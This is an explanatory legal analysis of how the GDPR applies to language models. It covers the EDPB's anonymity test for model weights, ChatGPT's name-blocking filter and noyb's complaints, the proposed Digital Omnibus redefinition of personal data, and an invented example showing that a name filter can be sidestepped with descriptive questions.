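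This position has a practical advantage. If a model's weights are personal data, a small company that downloads an open model may be responsible for facts about people it has never heard of. It could receive erasure requests that it lacks the money or expertise to carry out. Applying the law to the model's answers puts responsibility where a person is most likely to suffer harm.

In December 2024, the EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. The EDPB accepted that some models trained on personal data may be anonymous, but not that all of them are. Regulators have to assess each model. For it to be anonymous, two risks must both be insignificant:

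1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training material directly from the model, including by methods that recover data only with some probability;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they intended to.

An assessment of whether a model is anonymous has to consider all means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, as in Recital 26 of the GDPR. The EDPB's examples of evidence include how the developer selected and prepared the training data, what it did to limit outputs, and how the model performed against known attacks. A model designed to provide information about particular people whose data were used in training can't be anonymous.

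The EDPB's strongest argument is that the form of storage doesn't matter if people can get the information out. A compressed file, for example, contains no readable sentences, but people can still recover the text from it. If a model repeatedly gives an obscure person's correct birthplace, and a copy trained without texts about that person doesn't, the first model must have retained something about them. This holds even if the whole biography isn't stored in one place.

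Low scores on direct questions would not be enough to show that a model is anonymous, because the EDPB's test also covers queries that reach the same fact by description. If descriptions still worked about two times in three, as in the invented scores for Valmesk, a developer would struggle to argue that the risk of identification is insignificant.

The disagreement affects whether a remedy has to cover the model's weights or only the system's answers. If rights apply only to the answers, a filter could be enough, provided it also caught aliases and descriptions. If the weights are personal data, a filter may not be enough, because someone who obtains the weights without it may still be able to extract the facts. The EDPB's opinion guides regulators, but the CJEU would have the final say on how to interpret the GDPR.

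### Blocked names and complaints about ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". The same happened with other names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood. Turley and Hood had complained about false claims that ChatGPT made about them.

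OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored the name within days. It also said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It did not publish a full explanation of why it blocked each of the other names. ChatGPT could begin an answer and then stop when it reached the name, which is consistent with an output filter outside the model.

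Such a filter doesn't stop answers that leave out the name, and it affects everyone else with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, for instance, might be unable to get help with a class list. The errors don't show what information the underlying model held about any of these people.

The privacy organisation noyb had already challenged this kind of solution. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. The person had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block data for prompts such as the person's name only by blocking all the information about them. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in March 2025.

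That month, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town. By then, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation when asked about him. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and that a company can't comply with the law by hiding data from users while still processing it. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

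The wording of the GDPR gives noyb some support. It defines restriction of processing as marking stored data to limit their future use, and it treats restriction (Article 18) and erasure (Article 17) as separate rights. A name filter resembles restriction more than erasure, because the data remain and the system only stops using them in some answers.

OpenAI could reply that this argument assumes the model stores personal data, which Hamburg's regulator denies. It could also point to *Google Spain*, where changing the search results was enough even though the underlying page stayed online. Both complaints concern false statements, so they rely heavily on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. A decision on either might not settle what a developer must do about true facts that a model reveals only through a description.

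### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use. It wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

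The Commission also proposed a new Article 41a, which would allow further rules on when pseudonymised data are no longer personal for certain organisations (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus*).

The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the proposal narrowed the definition further than the court had in the SRB case, particularly by disregarding what later recipients could do. The National Law Review article criticises their reading of the court as too broad. The disagreement matters for models because developers typically provide their models' answers to other people, and some also release the weights.

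The change might help a developer less than it first appears. The developer's staff can ask the model about a clinic and then open the clinic's website, just as a user can. If the developer is reasonably likely to use those means, the vet would remain identifiable under the proposed wording. The developer would have a better argument if identifying her required something only a user had, such as a private staff list or personal acquaintance with her.

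The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal. An independent recipient could still treat data as non-personal if it had no reasonably likely means of identifying the people concerned. The law firm notes that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation take a similar line.

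The existing definition still applied as of November 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Legislators adopted the package's AI provisions, which are on a separate timetable, on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

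### A model that answers a description

Suppose a developer has removed Valmesk and the vet by name, and direct questions about either of them now produce a refusal. These invented exchanges show how the existing definition would probably apply to other answers:

| Question | Model's answer | Way to identify the person | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the author of *The Tin Cartographer* born? | Tartu | Look up the title | Yes |
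| Who works at the clinic on Mill Street? | A vet born in 1974 | Check the clinic's staff page | Probably |
| Which vet in the town was born in 1974? | The name of a different vet | Read the answer | Yes, about the vet it names |
| How many vets work in the town? | About 50 | None | No |

The first answer contains only a town, but the question identifies the person it concerns. In the second, the reader must take another step, much as OC's readers could consult the funding agency's website. The result could change if the clinic employed 200 vets and published nothing about them. Even then, a colleague might recognise the person, and readers with that kind of knowledge count under *OC v Commission*.

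The third answer is wrong, but false information can still relate to a real person. The fourth answer is about a group and doesn't help anyone pick out a member of it.

Even if an answer contains personal data, the developer doesn't necessarily have to erase them. Valmesk would need a ground under Article 17, and the developer could argue that people are entitled to information about a published novelist. That argument is stronger for her birthplace than for her medical history. The vet has a better claim because she has no comparable public role, although the clinic may have good reasons to publish her name and job.

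If the claim succeeds, the developer could cite *Google Spain* and offer to block only questions containing the name. But anyone could still get the facts, without special skill, by using the novel's title or the clinic's address in a question. Under the EDPB's approach, such questions would also count against treating the model as anonymous. Hamburg's approach would not require a change to the weights, but it would still allow a complaint about the answers.

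As in OC's case, it would be enough that someone was reasonably likely to identify Valmesk by asking about the novel. She wouldn't need to find a user who had actually done so.
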